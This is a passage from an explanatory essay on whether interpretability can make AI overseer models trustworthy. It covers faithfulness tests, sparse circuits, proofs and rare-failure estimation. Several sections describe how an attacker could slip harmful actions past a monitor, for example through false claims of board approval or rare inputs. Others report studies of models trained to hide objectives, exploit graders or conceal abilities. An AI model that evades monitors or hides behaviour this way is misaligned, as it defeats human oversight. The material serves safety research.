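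An extraction can also destroy a rare skill while barely changing the average loss. Suppose an overseer's ability to recognise stolen credentials affects one token in 100,000. If the extraction destroys this ability, the loss on those tokens might rise by 5, which cuts the probability of the right answer to about 1/150 of what it was. The average loss would rise by only 0.00005, or about 0.002 per cent for a model with Steerling-8B's loss of 2.72.

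The commenter's proposal relies on the same insensitivity, because it assumes that people can remove a rare, harmful mechanism without losing much. This is correct, but they could just as easily lose a skill that is needed equally rarely. Developers of an extracted overseer would therefore have to test it separately on the rare cases it is meant to catch.

It is no easier to settle whether people really understand the extracted part. A further reply pointed out that activations can leak information that an explanation leaves out, as the concept values did in Mahinpei and colleagues' experiments. It added that thousands of heuristics could each make sense and still do something unexpected together. Its writer put the chance that a superintelligent system could hide something harmful in a supposedly understood part at more than 0.1 per cent. However, the writer mainly doubted whether anyone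 could reach 99.9 per cent, and thought the proposal plausibly helpful if they could.

That assessment seems right. The proposal is a good reason to care about the strongest kind of understanding, but it does not yet describe anything people could use. The reason is stronger for models that are readable by design, where people can remove a part and run what is left.

### A thousand unexplained verdicts

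If people can explain 99.9 per cent of an overseer's verdicts and keep the whole model running, 1,000 of every 1,000,000 verdicts remain unexplained. How much these matter depends on which cases they involve.

If 10 of the million actions are harmful, as in the earlier example of false alarms, and the unexplained verdicts are scattered at random, there is about a 1 per cent chance that at least one harmful action gets an unexplained verdict.

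Explanations are more likely to fail on unusual inputs, because researchers build and check them mostly on ordinary ones. Suppose an overseer judges a million actions, 10 of them harmful, and 99.9 per cent of its verdicts can be explained. If all 1,000 unexplained verdicts fall among 10,000 unusual actions, one unusual action in 10 gets a verdict nobody can explain. If the 10 harmful actions are unusual too, the chance that at least one of them gets an unexplained verdict is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent.

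An attacker who could try many versions of an action might do better than chance and get all 10 into the unexplained group. The 99.9 per cent figure would then be no help in judging the actions that matter.

People could check the unexplained verdicts. At five minutes each, 1,000 verdicts would take one person about 10 working days, far less than reading everything. But they would need to know which verdicts are unexplained. Steerling-8B can partly show this, since it reports how much of each score came from its remainder. It doesn't show when a concept has become active for a reason that its name does not suggest, so a verdict based on that concept would be counted as explained.

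### Is full understanding a reasonable goal?

If the danger is concentrated in the unexplained part of a model, it makes sense to try to explain the whole model. Gao defended that aim in December 2025, when other researchers were giving it up. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where it could measure progress on practical tasks. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, now considers the most ambitious vision he once held for the field probably dead.

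Gao's other argument is that progress towards full understanding is measurable and has been quick. One way to measure it is to replace a model's activations with values computed from the written explanation and check whether the model still works. He also points to the shrinking size of circuits. In 2022, researchers studying how a small model chooses between two names found a circuit of more than two dozen whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and did not try to explain the MLPs. His team now needs about half a dozen channels and neurons to explain behaviours he considers roughly as complex. He grants that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team trained new models to be readable and the earlier researchers had to work with an existing one.

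He expects each interpretable model to help researchers build the next. For example, they would use what they learned from a fully interpretable GPT-1 to make an interpretable GPT-2. He accepts that full understanding might be impossible, but thinks the potential benefit justifies the risk.

The critic who replied that no human can hold all of a capable model's detail in mind also considered whether people could settle for arguments that fall short of proof but are much stronger than anything practical methods provide. Two findings about models' internals had made the critic less optimistic about this. One is self-repair, in which later components compensate for one that a researcher has removed, so the removed component seems to have done little. The other is negative heads, which are attention heads that make the answer favoured by the rest of the model less likely. Both make it risky to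 judge a part's role without knowing the others. The critic still wanted research into such arguments to continue, partly because its results may be more likely to apply to very different future systems.

Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that practical methods usually give developers a warning signal, and that training against this signal encourages a model to hide what it is doing. Developers who understood what caused the bad behaviour could fix that cause instead.

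Other defenders of interpretability ask for less than Gao does. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* concedes that understanding AI completely, down to the neuron, is neither likely nor desirable. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* uses a comparison with biology to answer the claim that faithful explanations must become too complex to be useful. It argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed, deterministic systems that people built, and that biologists are not discouraged by their harder task. That is a fair reason to keep trying, but the comparison also suggests that better understanding may not remove the need for testing, since after a century of progress in biology, doctors still need trials to find out a drug's side effects.

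The critic's objection is strongest against a general-purpose overseer. To fully understand a model that judges research code, people would have to understand everything it has learned about research. A model that only looks for passwords in outgoing messages has learned far less. Full understanding could be feasible for a narrow job like this, and it would rule out failures worth preventing.

### Does a person have to hold the explanation?

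The objection also assumes that a person has to do the understanding. Jason Gross, interviewed in *40* (2025), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, describes interpretability as compressing explanations of large models, and uses proofs to measure the compression. A network that does well on new inputs cannot be just a table of its training examples, so it probably has a description shorter than its list of weights. For a model with billions of weights, that description might still be too long for anyone to read.

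A computer could hold the full explanation of a model instead of a person, if people had a reason to trust the computer. The study of single weights shows on a small scale how this might work. An opaque language model wrote a description of each weight, and nobody needed to trust that model because a simple program scored each description by running the sparse model with the weight switched on and off. A person can understand that scoring rule completely without reading tens of thousands of descriptions.

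The rule checks the descriptions only on the text that the program runs, so, like any other test record, it doesn't cover inputs that nobody has tried. A machine-checked proof could cover them, but a person would still have to understand the claim being proved. For an overseer, the claim might be that it never accepts approval from anyone outside a fixed list. Somebody would have to write the list and work out what counts as approval.

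## How can one test whether an explanation is true of the model?

A clear explanation of an overseer's verdicts is of little use if the overseer reaches them in some other way. Researchers can't look up how a trained network works, so they test an explanation by changing the network's activations and observing the output. If the explanation is true, some changes should leave the output the same and others should alter it in a particular way. A false explanation can still pass every test of this kind, though some tests are harder to pass than others.

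### Keeping the circuit or removing it

The most common test is whether a circuit can do the task on its own. A false explanation can pass this test because the program that finds circuits searches for sets of nodes that pass it. A model with 10,000 nodes has about 10⁸⁷ possible subsets of 30, and some of these may do the task in a way that the full model never does. Freezing thousands of nodes also introduces many errors at once, and the search can find a combination in which they cancel. Gao and colleagues also rescale and shift the pruned model's final scores, which helps their circuits pass, and they are unsure whether this is legitimate in general.

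The opposite test is to remove the circuit and see whether the model needs it. Korznikov and colleagues ran both tests on 16 circuits of 20 neurons each. When they kept only the circuit, the average score was 1.01, where 1 means matching the full model. (A circuit can score above 1 if the neurons outside it were lowering the probability of the right word.) When they removed only the circuit, the probability of the right word typically fell to 12 per cent of its original value, but in five of the 16 cases it stayed above 20 per cent. For some prompts, then, a small circuit reproduced the prediction, but the model had other pathways to the same word. An overseer with such a pathway could go on excusing thefts after its developers removed the circuit they thought was the cause.

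The removal test is easy to pass for a different reason. The model will fail without any part it relies on generally, even if that part doesn't do what the explanation claims. For example, a radio stops without its power supply, although the power supply doesn't choose the station.

Both tests concern only the location of a mechanism. If researchers call a neuron a "quote detector", the results will be the same whether or not the name is right. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns the two tests into formal statistical ones, adds a third for whether the circuit has superfluous parts, and applies all three to six published circuits. The formal tests give more rigorous results, but they still don't show whether the names are right.

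### Zero or average?

When researchers remove part of a model's activity, they have to put some value in its place. Suppose a neuron's output always lies between 9 and 11, and later layers depend on it being about 10. Setting it to zero will damage the model even if the small variations carry no information. Setting it to its average, 10, avoids this. But if a channel is always either +1 or −1, its average is 0, a value that later layers have never received from it.

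*Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety non-profit Redwood Research, objects to both methods because they put the model into unfamiliar states, can affect its performance unpredictably, and remove variation that the real model has to handle. Removing this variation can make a false explanation seem true. For example, if a component outside the circuit normally interferes with it, freezing that component makes the circuit look more reliable than it is.

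Gao and colleagues reply that an unfamiliar state should harm a model much more often than it helps, so average ablation is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. They also average over the whole training text, which makes the test harder than averaging over only the task's prompts. Averages over those prompts would let the frozen nodes carry whatever the prompts have in common.

They rejected a third option, copying in a node's activity from a paired prompt that has a different right answer. In their task about the type of a variable, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so swapping activity between them never disturbs the part of the circuit that copies the name. An explanation that left out this part would still pass the test.

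### The February 2026 replication

In February 2026, a researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the sparse-circuit work and found that pruning can produce misleading circuits. The researcher trained sparse models on simple stories and used three tasks:

- choosing "he" or "she" to match a name earlier in the sentence
- choosing "him" or "her" in sentences with two people, such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged …", where the pronoun refers to the first person
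- choosing a full stop or a question mark

The original result largely held. On both pronoun tasks, sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable.

The researcher then invented a nonsense task, in which the model had to follow a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". There was no reason for the full model to have learned this, but pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95 per cent accurate. The real version of the task needed only about 10 nodes, but a circuit of 30 is still small enough to draw and explain.

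Even on real tasks, the circuits did not always work the way the full model did. In the full model, one attention head attended from the end of the sentence to the name. In the pruned model, the same head spread its attention evenly over all the words. It still succeeded only because the surviving value channels were nearly inactive on everything except names. Another node was active on male names in the full model but on female names after pruning. A third distinguished questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activity did not predict whether a sentence was a question.

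The last experiment tested the circuits on unfamiliar prompts. In every prompt used for pruning, the two people had opposite genders. A circuit could therefore do well by finding the first person's gender, which is the right method, or by finding the second person's and choosing the opposite pronoun. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times from different random starts, and 77 runs met the loss target. When both people had the same gender, many of the 77 circuits gave the right pronoun a probability close to zero. The full model gave it 81 per cent on average, so it cannot have been relying on the second person's gender.

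Part of the problem may be the final rescaling step, LayerNorm. Pruning shrinks the total activity in the model, and LayerNorm then magnifies what is left. A few nodes that contributed only slightly to the right answer in the full model can therefore appear to produce it alone. When the researcher held the rescaling at its original level, the circuits became much larger. The change made them more reliable on same-gender prompts in a larger model but less reliable in a smaller one.

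The researcher blames the pruning method and draws no conclusion about whether sparse training is promising. The researcher set removed nodes to zero, because this gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. The researcher later thought that averages might have given more faithful circuits, though with about 100 nodes for a task as simple as matching a pronoun to a name. The replication therefore shows that a small circuit with a low task loss can be wrong, but not that the circuits for quotation marks and brackets are wrong. Nobody yet knows whether sparse models would keep their 16-fold advantage in circuit size under a stricter test.

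### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

Causal scrubbing tests what an explanation implies about each part, as well as which parts it includes. It works as follows:

1. Researchers write the explanation as a diagram that matches components of the model to steps of a simple procedure.
2. A program picks an input at random. For each component in the diagram, it finds another input on which that step would have the same result, and uses the component's activity from there.
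3. For components that the explanation treats as irrelevant, the program uses their activity on any random input.
4. It repeats this for everything that feeds into each component, back to the input itself, and measures how well the model still performs.

Suppose the input is three numbers, and the explanation is that component *A* computes whether the first exceeds 3, *B* whether the second does, and *D* whether either does. *A* should give the same result on the inputs (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4), so the program may swap *A*'s activity between the two inputs. It may also swap *D*'s, because at least one of the first two numbers exceeds 3 in both cases. It may not swap *B*'s, because 6 exceeds 3 and 0 does not.

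If *L* is the intact model's loss, *L*ₛ its loss after the swaps, and *L*ᵣ its loss when someone shuffles the right answers at random, then

performance recovered = (*L*ᵣ − *L*ₛ) / (*L*ᵣ − *L*)

Redwood Research tried this on a small transformer that decides whether a string of brackets is balanced. Less detailed versions of its explanation recovered 84 and 88 per cent of the model's performance, but the full version recovered only 72 per cent. A more detailed explanation permits more swaps, so it has more chances to be wrong.

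The team also tested a well-known account of induction heads, which are attention heads that help a model continue a repeated phrase. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry". The account recovered 35 per cent of performance. Adding several pathways to the account, including one that compares three consecutive tokens instead of one, raised the figure to 86 per cent.

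Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are not fully faithful by this standard. In early tests, a check that only replaced the supposedly irrelevant nodes' activity with their activity on random text was much harder to pass than average ablation. They consider some version of causal scrubbing necessary for full confidence in a circuit.

A false explanation can still pass causal scrubbing if the test data don't distinguish it from the true one. Suppose developers believe that a unit in their overseer detects approval by someone with authority, but it actually detects the word "approved". If every approval in their test logs came from a real manager, the two explanations permit the same swaps and get the same score. A log containing a false claim that the board approved a theft would reveal the difference, but causal scrubbing can only use the data it is given.

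Errors on different inputs can also cancel out. If the swaps raise the loss on one input from 0.2 to 0.8 and lower it on another from 0.8 to 0.2, the average stays at 0.5 and the explanation gets a perfect score. When researchers tried causal scrubbing on small artificial networks with known workings, it accepted the correct explanations and could measure how wrong some others were, but it also accepted some false ones because of this kind of cancellation.

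Buck Shlegeris, one of the researchers behind causal scrubbing, later wrote that its main contribution was negative results, which led the team to give up interpretability research within months. He doubted that anyone had produced a very faithful explanation of a non-toy model, and preferred to judge methods by whether they help with practical tasks. A commenter replied that causal scrubbing had confirmed some explanations quite well, including one of how small networks do modular arithmetic (arithmetic that wraps around, as on a clock). So far, these successes are limited to very small models.

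### Computing activations from the explanation

In a more demanding test, researchers write a rule that predicts how active a unit will be, then replace the unit's real activity with the rule's output. For the neuron that distinguishes double quotation marks from single ones, the rule might give 1 at an opening double quote, −1 at an opening single quote and 0 everywhere else. If the model works as well as before, the rule captures what the rest of the model uses from that neuron.

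Gao and colleagues did something similar while simplifying their bracket-counting circuit. Two attention layers write to the same channel, and the researchers suspected that the later one only amplifies the earlier one. They replaced the later layer's contribution with a simple linear formula based on the earlier layer's. The loss over the whole training text rose by 0.0007 per token, compared with 0.004 when they set the contribution to zero, so the formula captured about five sixths of the later layer's effect on the loss. They warn that such replacements can hide superposition if used freely.

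Some newer tools automate the test. In a natural language autoencoder, one model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone (*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). A good reconstruction shows that the description contains the information in the activation, but a person might still understand the description differently than the second model does.

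A false rule can pass if it is wrong only in rare cases, because these barely affect the average loss. Testing one unit at a time also misses errors that add up when every unit follows its rule.

### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

If the parts of a model outside a circuit are irrelevant, it should not matter which of them are switched off. An adversarial test uses a search program to find the combination that does the most damage. Pruning can make a circuit look accurate by removing outside components whose effects cancel out. The search program can expose this by removing one of those components and keeping the other.

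Researchers who break a network's weights down into simpler components have moved towards this approach. They first removed components at random, then let an adversary choose which ones to remove. They found that an adversary that can make a new choice for every input can exploit random noise and make even a true explanation fail the test, so they make it choose one combination for a whole batch of inputs. Redwood Research proposed a related fix for causal scrubbing, letting an adversary add details to the explanation to expose what it leaves out.

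A false explanation passes the test if the search misses the damaging combination. It may also pass if the important mechanism responds only to a rare phrase that is not in the batch.

### Predicting what the model will do next

These tests all use inputs that researchers already have. An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something surprising about inputs that nobody has tried. The best example is Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit. An attention head in layer 2 averages the signals from opening brackets over the text, and a head in layer 4 compares the average with a threshold.

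If the text so far has *n* tokens, *m* of them opening brackets, and each bracket gives a signal of strength *v*, the model closes with two brackets when

*vm* / *n* > *θ*

where *θ* is the threshold. Suppose *v* is 1 and *θ* is 0.15. A nested list with two opening brackets in 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, so the model correctly closes it with two. If the list grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1 and the model uses only one. A flat list with one opening bracket in 10 tokens also averages 0.1, which is correctly below the threshold. But a code comment that adds two tokens, one of them a stray opening bracket, raises the average to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model wrongly uses two.

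These numbers are invented, but the full model did make both kinds of error, and its errors on long lists closely followed the strength of the averaged signal. This is much better evidence than a low task loss, because the researchers did not choose the circuit to predict mistakes.

The result is not conclusive, because a different mechanism could cause the same mistakes, as may have happened in the dense models that also failed on long lists. It is strong evidence that the sparse model averages something over the text, but weaker evidence about which channels and heads do so.

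*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) turned prediction into a test that a program can run thousands of times. An AI agent looks for unexpected behaviour in a model, edits the prompt and measures whether the behaviour changes. In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B misdescribed the range of a function called "randomNum" in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake once in 30 attempts.

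They then gave a second agent the original conversation and asked it to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three tools that describe a model's activations. None of the tools improved predictions for either of the two main models tested. This was true of predictors from three companies, and remained true after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agents used the tools. The descriptions usually mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them. Among edits that changed the behaviour, descriptions from the natural language autoencoder stated the causal link only 0.6 per cent of the time.

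All three tools explain dense models that are already trained. A model with a concept layer, such as Steerling-8B, might do better because the layer at least shows how much each concept contributes to the next word. The same test could measure whether such a model does better.

### When a simplified model meets something new

Explaining a model means simplifying it, and the simplification may be accurate only on the inputs used to make it. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to match 20 kinds of brackets nested up to 10 deep. They then simplified the vectors that determine which tokens the second layer attends to. One method kept only the few directions in which these vectors vary most.

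With just four directions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost every time on bracket patterns from training. On new patterns, it often disagreed with the original, which was still nearly perfect. The strongest directions recorded rough facts, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even. These were enough for familiar patterns, but new ones depended on finer distinctions that the simplification had discarded.

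A different simplification, which made the attention layer attend only to its single best match, erred in the opposite direction. It reproduced the original model well except on brackets nested deeper than in training, where it did slightly better than the original. Someone who relied on it to judge an overseer would have expected fewer mistakes than the overseer would make.

The problem also appeared in four-layer models trained to complete Java code. Simplified versions were less faithful on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The worst case was an attention head that helps the model repeat a word from earlier in the code. After the researchers simplified it, the model's predictions matched the original's on 75 per cent of repeated words in Java but on as few as 61 per cent in other languages. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so the problem does not occur with every kind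 of unfamiliar code.

The researchers used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They suggest that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger discrepancies, as the replication later found with its same-gender prompts. Sparse training reduces the need to simplify, because a reader can follow the weights directly, but pruning a sparse model is also a simplification.

### Networks built to a known design

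Researchers can check their tests on networks whose workings they already know. Tracr, a compiler from 2023, translates a short, readable program directly into the weights of a transformer. According to *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, such a network is readable because of how it was compiled rather than anything it learned. Because researchers know the original program, they can write a true explanation and several false ones and see which a test accepts. Researchers found the false positives in causal scrubbing in artificial networks of this general kind.

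Trying a test on a compiled network is a good way to find flaws in the test, but it gives little evidence that the test will work on a trained model. A compiled network does one small task in an orderly way, without the redundant pathways and partly learned behaviors that make trained networks confusing.

### Looking for a planted flaw

In an auditing exercise, one group trains a flaw into a language model and another tries to find it. In a 2025 exercise, three of four teams discovered that a model had been trained to pursue a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers. In another exercise that year, auditors who could only talk to the models failed to identify those that were hiding their abilities.

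*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent as the auditor, because people cannot repeat an exercise once they know the answer. The researchers made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B that had 14 hidden behaviours between them, such as favouring Russia's interests or flattering the user, and trained the models not to confess. The agent could chat with each model, use one extra tool, and make ten guesses.

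With chat alone, the agent found the behaviour 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue, which raised the figure to 58 per cent. Tools that read or changed activations did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but made the agent slightly worse on models trained more strongly not to confess. Some helped with particular flaws. A sparse autoencoder raised detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8, though a tool that only varied the prompts reached 15.

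The agent got its best results by studying what the models wrote. An auditor can therefore find a flaw without understanding the model, and a correct guess does not show that any explanation of the model's internals is true.

Planted flaws may also be unrealistically easy to find. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) planted three harmless quirks in small models, including a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that the models showed each quirk about equally often, but how easily the tools found a quirk still depended heavily on the method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers blended them into the model's original training, which is closer to how real flaws arise. They were generally much harder to find in models that had learned them by imitating another model's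 answers.

When an explanation is tested on models with known flaws, the flaws themselves need to be verified. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models before using them. To pass, a model had to show its expected behaviour in more than half of its responses to suitable prompts, and clearly more often than an unmodified model. Only seven passed, and the paper's method worked on all seven. An auditor who found no flaw in the other six would not necessarily be wrong, because those models may not have had the flaws they were supposed to have.

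Companies already use some of these tools on real models. While training Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's researchers used natural language autoencoders to find cases in which the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. These cases are useful leads, but nobody deliberately trained the behaviour into the model, so there is no known answer to check them against. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes from recent experiments that current tools for reading a model's internals give auditing agents no clear advantage.

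All these exercises used dense models. To test a readable overseer in the same way, its developers could train several copies and teach some to accept approval from groups like "the board". One team would try to identify the altered copies from the verdicts alone, and another would also see the explanations. If the second team did no better, the explanations would have added nothing.

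## Can understanding of a model be turned into a guarantee about it?

Gao and colleagues' explanation of bracket counting correctly predicted mistakes on new inputs, but anyone relying on an overseer would want to know how often it will fail across all the inputs it might receive. Researchers have tried to calculate this from a model's weights, either by proving a limit on how often it fails or by estimating the probability of failure. If these methods worked, they would be most useful for rare failures, which ordinary testing is very unlikely to find.

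### How many tests would be enough?

If a model passes all *n* randomly drawn tests, the tester can rule out, at 95 per cent confidence, only failure rates above about 3/*n* (the 3 is −ln(0.05), rounded). Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million therefore takes about three million tests without a failure. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/*n*, so the tester would need about 4.7 million tests. A person who spent five minutes checking each of three million verdicts would need 250,000 hours, more than a century of full-time work.

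A clean record also gives almost no information about failure rates far below 3/*n*. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰. And the bound holds only for inputs drawn the same way as the tests. If all of an overseer's failures involve one unusual kind of log, and an attacker makes that kind 1,000 times more common, a failure rate of one in a million becomes one in a thousand.

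### Proofs that use an explanation

A proof can cover every input without running the model on each one. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) showed in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* how an explanation of a model can shorten such a proof. They trained 151 tiny transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one attention head and no MLP, and their average accuracy was 99.92 per cent.

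The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the answer. In a list with a 50 and three 40s, nearly all the attention goes to the 50. If the 40s are replaced with 49s, the 50 gets only about 53 per cent, so small disturbances matter more.

Each proof consists of a program that reads a model's weights and calculates a lower bound on its accuracy, and an argument that this bound is valid whatever weights the program reads. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by how much computation the program does.

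The simplest program runs the model on all 16.8 million possible lists. It takes about a minute, gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model. But each extra number multiplies the number of cases by 64. Gross told AXRP that for lists of 20 numbers, this method would need roughly as much computing power as training GPT-4.

Because attention averages what it copies, Gross and colleagues could prove that if a model is right on certain simple lists, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the lists that combine them. The program then has to check only the simple lists. Attention also depends almost entirely on a number's size, so the program can treat all the numbers well below the largest as one group and assume the worst case within it.

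| What the proof relies on | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Simple lists standing in for the rest | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also how attention depends on size | 2 million | 70.2% |

Shorter proofs give weaker guarantees. A guarantee of 95.3 per cent accuracy allows almost 790,000 wrong answers, although a typical model gives only about 13,000. The guarantee is also for average accuracy, whereas an overseer's users care most about a few dangerous cases. Gross says that the same kind of proof can give those cases more weight, but that the bounds might become much worse.

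### How small errors add up

A proof must hold even if the activity that an explanation leaves out as irrelevant takes the most damaging values possible. Causal scrubbing is a weaker test because it replaces that activity with activity from random inputs.

Suppose a model's answer depends on 100 small, unrelated errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. Most of them will cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the model will almost never make a mistake. In the worst case, however, all the errors have the same sign and add up to 1. A proof that uses only the size of each error cannot rule this out, so it cannot show that the model is right.

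Gross and colleagues ran into this problem with the attention scores, which come from multiplying four matrices together. One simple pattern, in which attention rises with size, is about 620 times stronger than the next strongest. Gross thinks that keeping only this pattern would make the model slightly more accurate, so the rest seems to do nothing useful, but it is not exactly zero. To save calculation, the researchers bounded the error in each matrix separately, which meant assuming that the errors reinforced each other at every multiplication. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee useless.

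They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. Gross said that "essentially all" of a proof deals with these errors.

The difficulty is informative because a proof gets stuck where the explanation is incomplete. Among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee was stronger for models in which the simple pattern was more dominant. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, however researchers found it, by how short a proof it gives and how tight the bound is.

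### Later proofs and larger models

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extended the approach to the MLP in a network that adds numbers the way a clock adds hours. The MLP approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. Knowing this, the researchers could bound its behaviour by going through the weights once and the inputs once, instead of going through all the weights for each input. Gross says the bounds are loose because nobody understands why the network's particular rectangles approximate the area so well.

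For language models, researchers have so far proved much narrower statements. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) turns an explanation of a circuit into claims that can be checked by a solver, a program that looks for a proof or a counterexample. The claims cover a finite set of inputs for one task and a limited choice of answers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that facts about attention, such as which tokens receive the most, hold under all sufficiently small changes to a single input.

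Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked with GPT-2 and other small language models. They tested whether a sparse autoencoder stays close to the model it explains when someone replaces words with synonyms. If *H* is the model's activations at some layer and SAE(*H*) is the autoencoder's version, a certificate states that

|*H* − SAE(*H*)| ≤ *δ*

for every number in *H*, and for every *H* in a region that contains the reworded sentences. A verifier, which calculates everything a network could output from a whole region of inputs, proves that some value of *δ* is large enough. An attack that searches the region for bad cases shows how small *δ* could possibly be.

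In one early layer of GPT-2, *δ* was provably below 1, about as much as the synonyms themselves changed the model's activations. The errors were larger in later layers, and the attacks confirmed that this was not just a weakness of the verifier. In one example, replacing a word with a synonym changed the most active features from ones about cultivating a pathogen to ones about workplace culture. Someone relying on those features would have blocked the original request and allowed the reworded one.

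These certificates cover one layer at a time. The verifiers cannot yet track a region of inputs through an entire language model, so Ladner and Althoff build a new region at each layer from the activations they recorded there.

### Estimating instead of proving

ARC, which funded Gross and colleagues' project, avoids worst-case assumptions by estimating a model's behaviour from its structure. Suppose a ReLU neuron multiplies two independent inputs by 3 and 4 and adds the results. If each input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the sum has a standard deviation of √(3² + 4²), or 5. A short calculation then gives the neuron's average output as 5/√(2*π*), or about 2, without any sampling.

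ARC does something similar for whole MLPs. Its algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs, then calculates the averages, spreads and finer details of each layer's values from those of the previous layer. For MLPs with random weights, it estimates the average output more efficiently than sampling. ARC conjectures that some method of this kind can at least match sampling for any architecture, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

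Trained networks are harder because training creates connections between weights that a random network would not have. ARC's 2026 statement of its programme sets out a plan for dealing with them:

1. Watch training and detect structure as it appears in the weights.
2. Use this structure to correct the estimator.
3. Estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure on the inputs the model will meet.
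4. Train the model further to make that estimate acceptably small.

ARC wants to watch training because the finished weights may not be enough to understand a model. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody could learn more in a practical amount of time by reading it than by running it. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, inspecting them would be no more useful than running the model. Developers of interpretable-by-design models try to prevent this by restricting the form the weights can take.

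An estimate of this kind is not a proof. It treats quantities as independent unless someone has found a connection between them, and ARC acknowledges that it can be badly wrong if an undiscovered connection exists. Gross suggests using proofs for the parts of a network that people understand and default assumptions for the rest.

Paul Christiano, who recently returned to lead ARC, says in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that the programme rests on two bets. He thinks it very likely that every regularity in a computation has an explanation. He gives less than even odds that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the regularity. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete, and says there is a good chance that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months.

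### Estimating rare outputs

Wu and Hilton tested early versions of such estimates on transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed the models eight kinds of random text, including strings of Python tokens and Spanish words, and estimated how often a given token would be the model's top prediction. They chose tokens whose true probabilities, measured by running each model about 4.3 billion times, lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model, too few for most of these tokens to be the top prediction even once under ordinary sampling.

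Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the rare token and then correct for the search. If the search makes an input 1,000 times more likely than normal, each success on that input counts as a thousandth of a success. These methods gave the best estimates.

Another method splits each recording of the model's final activations into two parts, pairs every first part with every second part, and counts how many combinations would produce the token. *n* recordings give *n*² combinations, so 65,536 runs yield about 4.3 billion. The method did worse than the search methods but better than ordinary sampling.

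Multiplying the rates of two conditions gives the rate at which they occur together only if they are independent. Suppose an overseer fails only when a log contains both a stolen password and approval from "the board", and each appears in one ordinary log in 1,000. If they appear independently, a developer can estimate each rate from a few thousand logs and multiply them to get a failure rate of one in a million. But an attacker would put both in the same log. The estimate would be correct for ordinary logs but of very little use for predicting failures under attack.

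Wu and Hilton still see promise in methods that do not have to find a failure first. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that turns any input into a random-looking string. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular string, but the probability of that string is easy to estimate by treating the output as random. A search would similarly fail to find a backdoor triggered only by a long, secret password.

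*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) improved on the activation method by breaking a rare event into more common steps. For example, an event with a probability of one in a million might consist of six steps, each with a probability of one in ten given the one before. The new estimates were more accurate than the earlier method's on the one-layer and four-layer models, and about as accurate on the two-layer model. When the scoring penalised underestimates much more heavily than overestimates, however, the earlier method could score better because it tended to overestimate, which is the safer error for an overseer.

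They also point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. Nobody would know those probabilities for a real overseer.

### Models with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, published in January 2026, shows how far this work has to go. It contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks such as finding the position of the second-largest number in a list.

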